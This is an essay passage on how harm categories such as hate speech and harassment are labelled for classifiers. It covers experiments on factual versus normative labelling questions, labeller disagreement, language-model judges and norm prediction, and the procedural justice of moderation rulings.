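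A trained classifier does not need a definition that people can read. Training might find a pattern in the messages and their context if there is one, but if there is none, the classifier could match its training examples and then fail unpredictably on new ones. Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help to explain how people classify cases without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses small networks trained on moral cases to raise doubts about this, and relies on the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one with limited length and complexity. A network is a finite procedure for turning characters into verdicts, so one that judged every new message correctly would contain a pattern of the kind Jackson, Pettit and Smith predict, though probably not a surveyable one. A network's failures would prove little about whether such a pattern exists, because the network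 might only have needed more examples or more context.

Language models also differ from the outsider in McDowell's argument, who has only neutral descriptions. The models' training text is full of people calling one another cruel and arguing about whether the word applies. A model that classifies cruelty well may therefore have learned how people who share the evaluation talk about cruelty.

There is some evidence that language models can extend rules to new cases. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people and four models short stories about rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs meant to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A guide dog violates the wording of this rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. Wording and purpose both still affected judgments in stories written after the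 models' training data ended, although people and models gave the wording slightly less weight than in older stories. However, the new stories had the same structure as the old ones and stated each rule's purpose, so recognising an unfamiliar form of cruelty is probably harder.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written definitions with examples more directly. They gave models that read both text and images either the policy of the social network Bluesky or posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The most useful examples were prototypical ones, the posts closest to the average for their category. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with prototypical examples. Missed posts and false alarms both lower F1, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers labeled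 only about 27 of these posts (2.7%) as harmful, so the scores are rough. Neither method was clearly more accurate, and both left many errors.

One of Bluesky's categories, "rude", is a thick term. Two of the models often disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable. One tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers reviewed these disputes, they agreed in only 40% of cases on which model had decided better. Both models had the same written policy, so its text did not settle how much weight to give the exceptions.

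### An experiment with four invented codes

Suppose that people can report the relevant features, whether or not those features have a neutral description. It seems to follow that a program can work out whether an item breaks a rule about them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four codes of conduct that they invented after looking at real ones. An item violates a code if it has any of three features:

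| Code | Features that violate it | Average gap between the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
| Meals, for a school | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Pets, for a block of flats | A dog that is large, not well groomed or apparently aggressive | About 20 points |
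| Comments, for an online forum | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

The researchers chose features that did not require specialist knowledge or guesses about anyone's intentions. For instance, they left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code. Each code had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition, giving 40,000 judgements per condition.

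One group answered a factual question about each feature, such as whether the dog in the picture appeared aggressive. These labellers did not know about the code, and the researchers worked out the verdict for them: if a labeller reported any of the three features, the item counted as a violation. Another group answered a normative question. They read the code, said whether the item violated it and then marked the features that justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual condition "descriptive", a word that other researchers use for something else.)

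Asking people whether something has the features a rule forbids should logically produce the same verdicts as asking whether it breaks the rule. If 12 of 20 people say a dog looks aggressive, about 12 of 20 people who know that aggressive dogs are forbidden should say that it breaks the rule. In the experiment, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two questions by 10 to 20 percentage points on average, and it was usually lower when labellers were asked about the rule. When the researchers let differences in opposite directions cancel out, the gap was still 15 to 20 points for meals and pets, and less than 8 for clothing and comments.

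Part of such a gap could arise from combining three answers. If labellers wrongly ticked each feature 5% of the time, independently of the others, their combined answers would wrongly indicate a violation for about 14% of harmless items. But labellers who were judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than labellers who were only describing the item. For example, they were less likely to report a significant amount of fried food, not just less likely to judge it a violation.

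Items varied widely around the averages. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was about 63% among meals whose features were contentious, meaning that at least 20% of the labellers who answered the factual question dissented.

### Testing other explanations

People who read a dress code know that the clothes are for an office or school, but someone asked only about skin exposure might be thinking of a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which labellers answered the factual questions but were also told the setting, for example that the task was to find out whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether a comment was respectful.

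The gap remained in all four cases. For meals and pets, adding the context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. Missing information about the setting is therefore not the main cause of the gap, although these labellers still did not know the exact rule or that their answers would be used to decide whether something broke it.

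The researchers also tested for framing and order effects in part of their data. It made no significant difference whether they asked about compliance or violation, or whether people gave their verdict before or after reporting the features.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Someone who wrongly describes a dog as aggressive has made a mistake about the world, whereas someone who wrongly finds a violation may harm its owner. A little decision theory shows how this could produce the gap. Let p be the labeller's confidence that the dog is aggressive, A the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed violation. Finding a violation has the lower expected cost if

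p > A / (A + M)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the labeller should find a violation at any confidence above one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds. A labeller who is 60% confident would then call the dog aggressive if asked for a description, but would not find that it broke the rule. This explanation fits the large differences for contentious meals, where labellers presumably had more doubt, but it is a hypothesis. In *Study*, an MIT News article, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team did not explicitly test why the gap occurs.

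### The cost of training on the wrong question

The gap carried over to classifiers. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on answers to the factual question and others on answers to the normative one, then tested how well both predicted people's verdicts on violations. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

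Switching from factual to normative labels also improved accuracy more than using a larger model. For comments, using a larger language model instead of a small one improved accuracy by 2.12% when both were trained on factual labels. Training the small model on normative labels instead improved accuracy by 5.54%, though results for comments varied considerably between training runs.

This test uses people's direct verdicts as the ground truth, so it favours models trained on such verdicts. One could object that the lenient labellers misapplied the code, since it forbids meals with a significant amount of fried food. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that their participants were not obviously making errors, and that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting on each fact. They consider it an open question which procedure is correct when the facts are ambiguous.

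Whether a rule violation can be reduced to factual features probably depends on the rule's purpose. If a platform wants a filter to reproduce its moderators' decisions, it should train the filter on decisions about violations. A regulator that wants cars to stop for every school bus with flashing lights doesn't want labellers to excuse drivers who fail to stop.

Developers may not know whether the labellers of their data were asked about factual features or rule violations. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice even when a system will judge violations, although companies disclose too little to prove it. They name the Perspective API as one example. They want dataset makers to publish the exact questions that labellers answered, and they advise users to test any such model on normative labels from their own setting.

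### The question and the subject matter

The gap was largest for photographs of meals and dogs, and smaller for comments, the only code about abusive language. If reducing violations to features failed only for harm categories, one would expect the opposite. The gap seems to come more from what the researchers asked than from what the labellers were looking at. Labellers of road scenes might likewise say that a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing more often than that a driver broke the law by failing to stop for that pedestrian. Nobody would conclude from this that "pedestrian" was a socially constituted category.

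The four codes differed in many ways besides their subject, so the experiment cannot show why the gap was larger for meals than for comments. The features of dogs and meals are also not purely physical. "Well groomed" is partly an evaluation, and people can disagree about how big a "large" dog is. The features in the comment code, such as obscene language, are even more evaluative. The experiment therefore tested whether verdicts follow from such features, but not whether the features can be described in neutral terms, which McDowell doubted.

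It is also uncertain how far the results extend to real moderation. The rules were invented, and the judgments had no real consequences. The labellers were recruited in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers selected items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so ordinary posts might produce a smaller gap. Professional moderators, who know a policy well and apply it daily, could be more or less lenient than these workers. According to Zewe, the team wanted to run a similar study with experts such as doctors or lawyers.

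### Factual questions and prescriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen, Hovy and Pierrehumbert (2022) had already drawn a related distinction and shown by experiment that it affects labels. In descriptive annotation, developers collect labellers' own views, for example of what is hateful, while in prescriptive annotation they ask labellers to apply one given rule. Balagopalan and colleagues object that both methods are factual in their sense, because in both, labellers decide whether a text has a certain feature rather than directly judging whether someone has violated a policy.

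The objection identifies a real omission, but the two distinctions are compatible. One concerns whose standard the labeller applies, and the other concerns what the labeller has to decide:

| | Factual question | Normative question |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's own view | Do you find this comment obscene? | Do you think this comment breaks the forum's rule against obscenity? |
| One given standard | Is this comment obscene according to our guideline? | Does this comment break the forum's rule, as our guideline explains it? |

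A company can therefore write a detailed guideline, train its labellers to follow it and still get labels that are too harsh for its purpose, because it asked whether content was obscene when it wanted to know whether the content broke a rule. Agreement among the labellers would not reveal the problem.

### Splitting the question for language models

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether language models also reach different verdicts when a question is split into parts, although neither repeated the experiment on people. In *To Jev or Not?*, ten models judged the same texts in two ways. In one, they said directly whether a text was hate speech. In the other, they answered separate questions, such as whether the text targeted people for their identity and whether it was abusive, and a fixed rule combined the answers. Both versions included the same definition.

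Across three collections of texts, splitting the question significantly improved the models' scores in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered them in 11. The other 13 were inconclusive. Some of the improvements came from models that had scored poorly on the direct question. One small model had labeled almost every comment in one collection hateful, and the separate questions removed 1,255 of its false positives.

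The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, behaved more like the people in the earlier experiment. When the question was split into separate ones, they caught more hateful texts but also raised more false alarms. This happened even though the rule for combining answers mostly required several to be yes, which should make a violation harder to find. In the experiment on people, one yes was enough. Other models changed in the opposite direction. On one collection, a model called Laya went from detecting 55% of hateful texts to 28%, most often because it answered that the abuse was not intentional.

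*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models, which are language models that decide whether an AI assistant's answer broke a rule. Each judge assessed 500 conversations against a simplified version of OpenAI's 57 rules for its models, both one rule at a time and all together. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this as a violation of a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all the rules.

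Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and almost all the changes were towards leniency when the judge saw the whole set. When Liao and colleagues made the judges give a verdict on each rule before an overall verdict, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the individual ones. The judges could therefore apply "any violation counts" correctly, but they interpreted each rule more leniently when they saw it with the others. The people who judged meals and dogs had likewise reported fewer of the features themselves.

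The result only partly resembles the human experiment, because Liao and colleagues asked about violations in both settings. Separate answers can therefore be harsher than a single verdict even without a factual question. A judge's overall verdict conflicted with its separate ones in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80% with all 57. Requiring the judge to go through the rules one by one reduced the conflicts for three of the models and increased them for two.

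## What disagreement among labellers shows

Suppose 60 of 100 people say a blurred photograph shows a pedestrian, and 60 of another 100 say a comment from an online argument is harassment. The two groups may be split for different reasons. The people judging the photograph probably lack evidence about a fact, whereas the people judging the comment may know all the relevant facts and apply different standards. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) mentions both kinds of cause for texts, listing missing context and unfamiliar slang as well as labellers' own beliefs and values.

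If labellers disagreed about harassment only because they lacked evidence, developers could solve the problem by collecting more context, just as they can buy better cameras. But if labellers apply different standards, more context may not reduce their disagreement.

### The convergence test

Researchers can tell the causes apart by improving the evidence and seeing whether the votes converge. Suppose a second camera recorded the same street in focus. When the 100 people see the sharp picture, 97 say there is a pedestrian, and the other three may have clicked the wrong button. For the comment, researchers supply the whole conversation and the history between the two people, but the vote stays near 60 to 40.

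The second result could arise if the readers came from two equally large groups, with 90% of one group and 30% of the other calling the comment harassment:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

The total does not show this division. Two people from the stricter group would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), two from the more lenient group 58% of the time, and one from each group only 34% of the time. If there were no groups and everyone had a 60% chance of saying yes, any two people would agree 52% of the time. Researchers can distinguish these situations only if they keep each person's labels and know something about the people who gave them.

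The test also helps to separate different standards from simple slips:

| Cause of the split | Pedestrian | Harassment | What should reduce the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A figure is blurred | Labellers cannot see an earlier quarrel | A sharper picture or the full conversation |
| Different standards | A cyclist is waiting at a traffic light | Labellers differ over how much rudeness people should tolerate | A shared rule |
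| Slips | A labeller clicks the wrong button | A labeller overlooks the word "not" | A second look |

A split that persists is weaker evidence than one that disappears, because labellers who share a standard may stay divided for lack of information. There may be no sharper picture of a distant figure, and nobody may be able to find out what a commenter intended. A persistent split also doesn't prove that a category is socially constituted, because labellers can disagree about the waiting cyclist even in a clear photograph.

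A cheaper clue is to let labellers answer that they can't tell. People who lack evidence should choose this answer more often than people with firm but opposed standards. Schwirten and colleagues count such answers in their measure of how ambiguous a picture is:

α = 1 − 2γ × |yes / (yes + no) − ½|

Here "yes" and "no" are the numbers of people giving each answer, and γ is the share who gave either one. If six people say yes and four say no, α is 0.8. If three say yes, two say no and five can't tell, α is 0.9. The scores are close, although half the people in the second case said they could not see well enough. Finding the cause of the disagreement therefore requires the separate counts as well as the score.

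### Disagreement about pictures

Research on object recognition comes close to providing a convergence test. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 photographs, about 51 for each. Participants chose among ten classes, such as cat, deer and ship. The researchers used photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. They explain that people make too few errors on sharp pictures of clearly separate classes to provide much information.

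Labellers disagreed little, even about the tiny pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) calculated an uncertainty score for each picture and found that more than 80% scored below 0.1, which suggests that the original labels mostly match people's answers.

ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, some of which are much harder to tell apart than cats and ships. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers use to compare classifiers and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks nearly the same to non-experts. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This evidence from outside the picture settled a question that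 a larger panel of non-experts might never have resolved.

Other disputes about ImageNet have no such solution. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points out that the dataset has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", although the photographs in each pair of classes are indistinguishable. Labellers working with Volkov and colleagues asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, so the team added tags for imitations and reflections. It had expected to settle its guidelines in advance, but kept finding such questions during the work.

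Labellers also need a standard for which objects to mention. Volkov and colleagues gave more than one label to 33.3% of the images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier projects. They had at first asked labellers to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to marking objects that stand out at first glance.

Much of the disagreement about pedestrians seems to come from missing evidence. Schwirten and colleagues found that ambiguity rose strongly with the share of a person's body that was hidden. However, they estimated answers to the question of whether an object was a human being, which leaves out disputes about whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian.

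Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a collection of driving images, and found at least 18% of pedestrians missing or inaccurately marked. To cover both issues, they asked 11 people per object whether it was a real human and 11 what the person was doing. They then multiplied the share who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing, walking or running. If 10 of 11 people saw a human but only 6 of 11 saw someone on foot, the result would be about 0.50, and the separate answers would show that the doubt was mainly about the activity. In practice, agreement was usually high.

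Label errors can also make a picture look harder than it is. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection meant to be difficult for classifiers, have a wrong label. When labels contradict each other, no detector can match all of them. *Label Convergence* (2024) proposes a way to calculate the highest score a detector can reach on such labels.

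Labellers of pictures sometimes apply different standards from one another, as labellers of hate speech do. But few people have a reason to object when the ImageNet researchers treat "laptop" and "notebook" as equivalent.

### Giving readers more context

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) cites research in which people's judgements of most comments changed when they saw more context. It also explains that people who lack context may imagine different contexts. For example, someone who imagines that a comment is a reply to an insult may judge it less harshly. But judgements can change without converging, since some people may switch from yes to no while others switch from no to yes.

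Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether people agreed more about inferences when they had more context. Participants used a slider to rate how likely one statement was to be true if another was true. Some saw only a pair of words, such as "boating" and "picnicking", some saw the words in sentences, and some saw a whole paragraph before the second sentence.

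The additional text made people disagree more. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people mostly agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. After reading about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled out picnicking, and a smaller group thought it left the matter open.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this study exploratory, because reading a paragraph takes more effort and tired people answer less consistently. But tiredness should scatter the answers, and would not by itself produce two clusters. Clustering increased between words and sentences, but not significantly between sentences and paragraphs. The study is also hard to treat as a convergence test, because the paragraph replaced a general question about boating with one about a particular canal, whereas a sharper photograph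 leaves the question unchanged.

In a separate set of 496 sentence pairs, labellers' answers formed two sizeable clusters for about 20% of the pairs. One dispute was over whether swatting something has to be forceful. That question involves no rule about how people should treat one another, so labellers can have lasting disagreements about a text even when they aren't applying a harm category.

### Hate speech with and without a rule book

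Another experiment changed the labelling standard but kept the evidence the same. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people in the United Kingdom to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The participants were randomly divided into three groups of 20. One group gave their personal feelings (descriptive annotation), and another applied detailed guidelines (prescriptive annotation). The third had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or people for belonging to one.

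| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.90% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 | 0.68 |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula for kappa. For the first group:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.67

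The observed 74% is therefore not much better than chance.

Chance agreement also shows how unevenly the group used the labels. With two labels, it equals p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of one label. A value of 0.67 means that one label made up about 80% of the answers, but not which one. The original labellers had, by majority vote, called 100 of these posts hateful and 100 not hateful, so at least about 30% of the new answers must have contradicted the original label.

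Every group read the same posts, so the large rise in kappa with detailed guidelines suggests that different standards caused much of the disagreement. But a rule can also produce agreement when evidence is missing. Schwirten and colleagues mention that a rule could always assign a person near a bicycle to the same class if both legs are not visible. Labellers following it would agree without seeing the legs any better. Guidelines for hate speech could similarly specify what labellers should assume when they do not know who is speaking.

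The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people could apply a particular rule book consistently, which is useful to a platform that has chosen that rule book. It does not show that the rule book describes hate speech correctly. People would agree even more closely on a rule that called a post hateful whenever it had an even number of words. A rival rule book that excluded men as targets might achieve the same kappa while giving some posts the opposite label.

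This is also true of borderline pedestrians. Waymo's labellers could all agree on how to label scooter riders, and Cityscapes' labellers could all agree on the opposite label. Rule books matter less for an adult walking across an empty road in daylight, because people would agree on the label without one.

The HateCheck test suite, which had a kappa of 0.93, includes only clear cases. In this experiment, Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which the original three labellers had split two to one. Neither figure therefore measures how much people disagree about ordinary posts.

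Labellers given the short definition agreed no more than those using personal judgement, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. One likely reason is that the definition uses the word "abusive", a thick term that labellers can interpret by their own standards. A definition may therefore leave most of the disagreement in place even when it looks like a shared rule.

A fuller experiment would give some labellers the whole conversation, some the guidelines, and some both. If the conversation alone increased agreement, missing evidence would be the better explanation for the disagreement. All the groups would have to be asked the same questions, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that people also answer differently when asked whether something is a violation instead of whether it has the relevant features.

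### Disagreement as data

Researchers have usually combined several people's labels into one by majority vote or averaging. Perspectivists object that this discards information. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, distinguish a weak form of perspectivism, which keeps each person's labels, from a strong form, which also uses them to train or test models.

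Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that the older practice confuses two meanings of "bias". A labeller whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the community a comment is about and understand an allusion the others missed. In that case the average is wrong, and a majority vote removes the best-informed answer. They also cite evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white labellers' answers.

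Keeping the disagreement can help even when there is a fact to discover. Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the full spread of people's answers instead of a single label per picture. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures that differed most from the training data. Schwirten and colleagues had some success with the opposite approach, improving a pedestrian detector by removing the most ambiguous examples from its training data. However, the detector became worse at finding people who were largely hidden, because many of the removed examples showed them.

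Vote shares mean different things for physical kinds and socially constituted categories. If 40% of people see a pedestrian in a blurred picture, engineers can treat this as a rough estimate of the chance that one is there, and program the car to slow down. But once a platform knows that 40% of fully informed readers find a comment hateful, there may be nothing left to estimate, and the platform still has to decide whether to remove the comment.

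Fleisig and colleagues support perspectivism but describe several unsolved problems. Researchers commonly use agreement to catch careless labellers, so those who want to preserve disagreement need another way to tell a minority opinion from a random click. They can include some examples with obvious answers, but this does not reveal who was careless on the difficult ones. Demographics also explain only part of the variation. In one study, race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. People's views on whether toxic content online is a problem helped a great deal.

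Evaluation is difficult as well. Most perspectivist papers still score their models against the majority label, according to a review that Fleisig and colleagues cite. Röttger and colleagues say that capturing a representative range of beliefs about each post could require dozens or even hundreds of labellers. They consider descriptive labels valuable for studying beliefs, but hard to use for training a model that must follow one policy.

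If harassment is opaque, meaning that a community can be wrong about what counts as harassment, then even a perfectly representative record of the community's opinions would preserve its mistakes. Perspectivists can answer that a majority vote also preserves those mistakes, and hides the labels of the few people who noticed them.

Perspectivism does not sharply separate harm categories from other classes. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that no clear set of tasks is free of disagreement. They report that people in different regions name the same pictured objects differently. In another case, Venezuelan labellers appeared to make errors because some Spanish words covered a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

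### Predicting what people find appropriate

Individual opinions can vary while their average stays stable enough to measure. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States. Each participant rated 50 situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each situation received about 40 ratings.

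The researchers then asked the language model GPT-4.5 to predict each average. Its average error was 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each came closer to the averages than at least 98% of the participants. Language models can evidently learn a good deal about American norms from text, even though many of these norms are unwritten.

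The comparison favours the models, because the participants were giving their own ratings, not predicting the average. Someone who knew the average perfectly but rated two points more strictly than other people would have an error of about 2. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they believe is a shared norm. They accept that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

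The models also made similar mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but the participants' average was 6.43, possibly because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also predicted too low a rating. All four models overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the cinema and underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble there. Across all situations, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

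These correlations matter to anyone who wants to replace a panel of people with a panel of models. If n models make errors of equal size and each pair has correlation r, averaging their predictions multiplies the variance of the error by

r + (1 − r) / n

The four models' errors have an average correlation of about 0.49, so averaging the models would reduce the typical error by only about 21%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Part of the correlation arises because the researchers compared every model with the same sample of people, whose averages are slightly inaccurate. But the median standard error of those averages was only 0.32 points, which is probably too small to explain most of the correlation. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence about a norm than it would be if their errors were independent.

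Once researchers have chosen a population and a question, they can estimate the population's average judgement, with some sampling error, just as they could estimate its average height. But the average alone does not settle whether someone has broken a norm. Kissing at the cinema received an average rating of 4.57, which could mean that most people have mild reservations or that some find it perfectly acceptable and others find it offensive. Someone also has to decide how low a rating must be to count as a violation. The situations were mostly about everyday manners, so good predictions of these ratings do not guarantee equally good predictions of judgements about harassment.

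### Which community's norms

The choice of population can reverse the result. In the invented example, 90% of one group and 30% of the other called the comment harassment. If the first group makes up 80% of the panel, 78% of the votes are for harassment. If it makes up 20%, 42% are, so the majority label changes even though the comment and the evidence are the same. For the sharpened photograph, developers could recruit almost any panel of people with adequate eyesight without reversing the result.

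Strimling and colleagues studied only the United States and say their models might do less well with the norms of culturally distant societies. Norms can also differ between communities much smaller than a country. A forum for surgeons may accept jokes that would upset their patients, and an office may have its own norms about sending messages at night. Little may have been written about these norms, so a newcomer has to learn them by watching what people do and what they object to.

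*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning in simulated places such as a café and a clothing store. Each place had a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to use or how to queue. A newcomer had 200 steps to observe the others, and the software marked their violations with a red cross. The researchers then counted how often the newcomer completed a new task there without breaking the norm.

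The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of these tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so it had more trouble discovering the norm than following it. Human participants reached 88.0%, but this figure uses only the best performance observed for each norm, so a typical person may do worse.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. GPT-5.6 Sol at one point believed that nobody could go near members of another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished but gave up the belief only after one of its own moves was penalised. The people in the study more often reported learning from what happened to others.

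Real communities could be easier or harder to learn about. Their norms are rarely as arbitrary as those in the simulation, so general knowledge helps. But people often object privately, much later or not at all, whereas Li and colleagues made every sanction public and immediate. A developer who studied only the visible objections on a forum might conclude that its members accept conduct that many silently resent.

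Developers can reduce this problem by asking members directly, but they first have to decide who counts as a member. The sender and target of a harassing message may belong to different communities, and the target may have left the forum because of such messages. A survey can measure each group's norms, but its results don't determine which group's norms should apply to the message.

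## Who has the authority to fix a category's boundary

An organisation with enough authority can decide whose norms should apply to a message, which a survey cannot determine. A platform can specify what it will treat as hate speech, just as Arizona's lawmakers specified that most wheelchair users count as pedestrians. Whether a post breaks the policy then seems as much a question of fact as whether someone in a wheelchair is on the road. If so, stipulated definitions remove the difference between harm categories and physical classes, at least for people who build classifiers.

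Some developers already work this way. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a system that retrieves the relevant parts of a written hate speech policy and classifies a post as within or out of policy, without having to determine what hate speech really is. In-house safety experts wrote the policy, which lists the protected identities and kinds of hate, with explanations and examples of edge cases.

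A definition can reasonably be chosen to suit its purpose. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a platform protecting its users may want a broader definition of hate speech than a law enforcement agency, which can act only when something is clearly punishable. They also point out that Belgian criminal law protects groups defined by language, while Dutch law does not. A filter for each country can follow that country's list, so nobody has to conclude that one country is mistaken about hate speech.

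But adopting a policy settles only which text applies, and people still have to interpret it. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's, and many of those words are thick terms such as "insult" and "contempt". Even courts have difficulty interpreting hate speech laws consistently, according to Khurana and colleagues. Platforms therefore also appoint people to make rulings, and it matters whether those rulings can be wrong.

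### Rulings that are final and rulings that cannot be wrong

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a game that people at first play without a scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and sometimes disagree, so they appoint a scorer and add a second rule that makes the scorer's rulings final. Hart argues that the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so the score is not simply whatever the scorer says it is. If the scorer awards a goal when the ball never crossed the line, the goal counts, but the scorer has made a mistake.

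Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice. The scorer can't be wrong, but has no rule to consult when deciding. Moderators would be in the same position if a platform told them that hate speech is whatever they decide to remove.

Moderation normally resembles the first game. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had given a warning label and judged them again using the platform's own categories. They found 83.7% of the posts harmful. They have no official standing and may be wrong about some of the other 16.3%, but their check makes sense only if Bluesky's rulings can be mistaken.

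Appeals rest on the same assumption. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about individual posts. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* describes a drag artist's video that Meta removed for containing a banned slur. The artist had used the term as a self-description, which Meta's policy expressly allows. Without an appeal, Meta's ruling would have been final but still wrong under its own rules.

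Lawmakers write the rule for who counts as a pedestrian, and courts apply it. Suppose a judge in Arizona mistakes an electric wheelchair for a manual one that qualifies as a bicycle. Once the last appeal has failed, the law will treat the person as a cyclist, but the ruling will still be wrong because the chair has a motor. Meta's decision in the drag artist's case also depended on a fact it could get wrong, which was whom the slur referred to. When everyone agrees on what happened and a moderator has to decide whether an insult was serious enough to break a rule, it is less clear what could make the ruling mistaken.

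### Whether a fair procedure can make a label correct

One possible answer is that nothing could, and that the correct label for such a post is simply whatever a fair procedure produces. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result:

- **Perfect procedural justice:** there is an independent standard for the right result, and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If people want equal slices of cake, whoever cuts the cake should take the last slice.
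- **Imperfect procedural justice:** there is an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only people who committed the offence, but even a well-run trial can convict someone who did not.
- **Pure procedural justice:** there is no independent standard, and the result is fair because people followed a fair procedure. After a series of fair bets, however the money ends up distributed is fair.

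A program that searches posts for words on a published list is a nearly perfect procedure for enforcing a ban on those words. Most moderation appeals are imperfect procedures, like trials, because the policy sets the standard and reviewers sometimes fail to meet it. Under the stipulation argument, moderation is also an imperfect procedure, since a post either breaks the policy or doesn't before anyone has ruled on it.

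For posts that the policy leaves open, a platform could use pure procedural justice, drawing a panel by lot from the communities concerned and accepting its vote as the correct label. This would help with the problem of whose norms apply, because the panel could include members of both the sender's and the target's communities.

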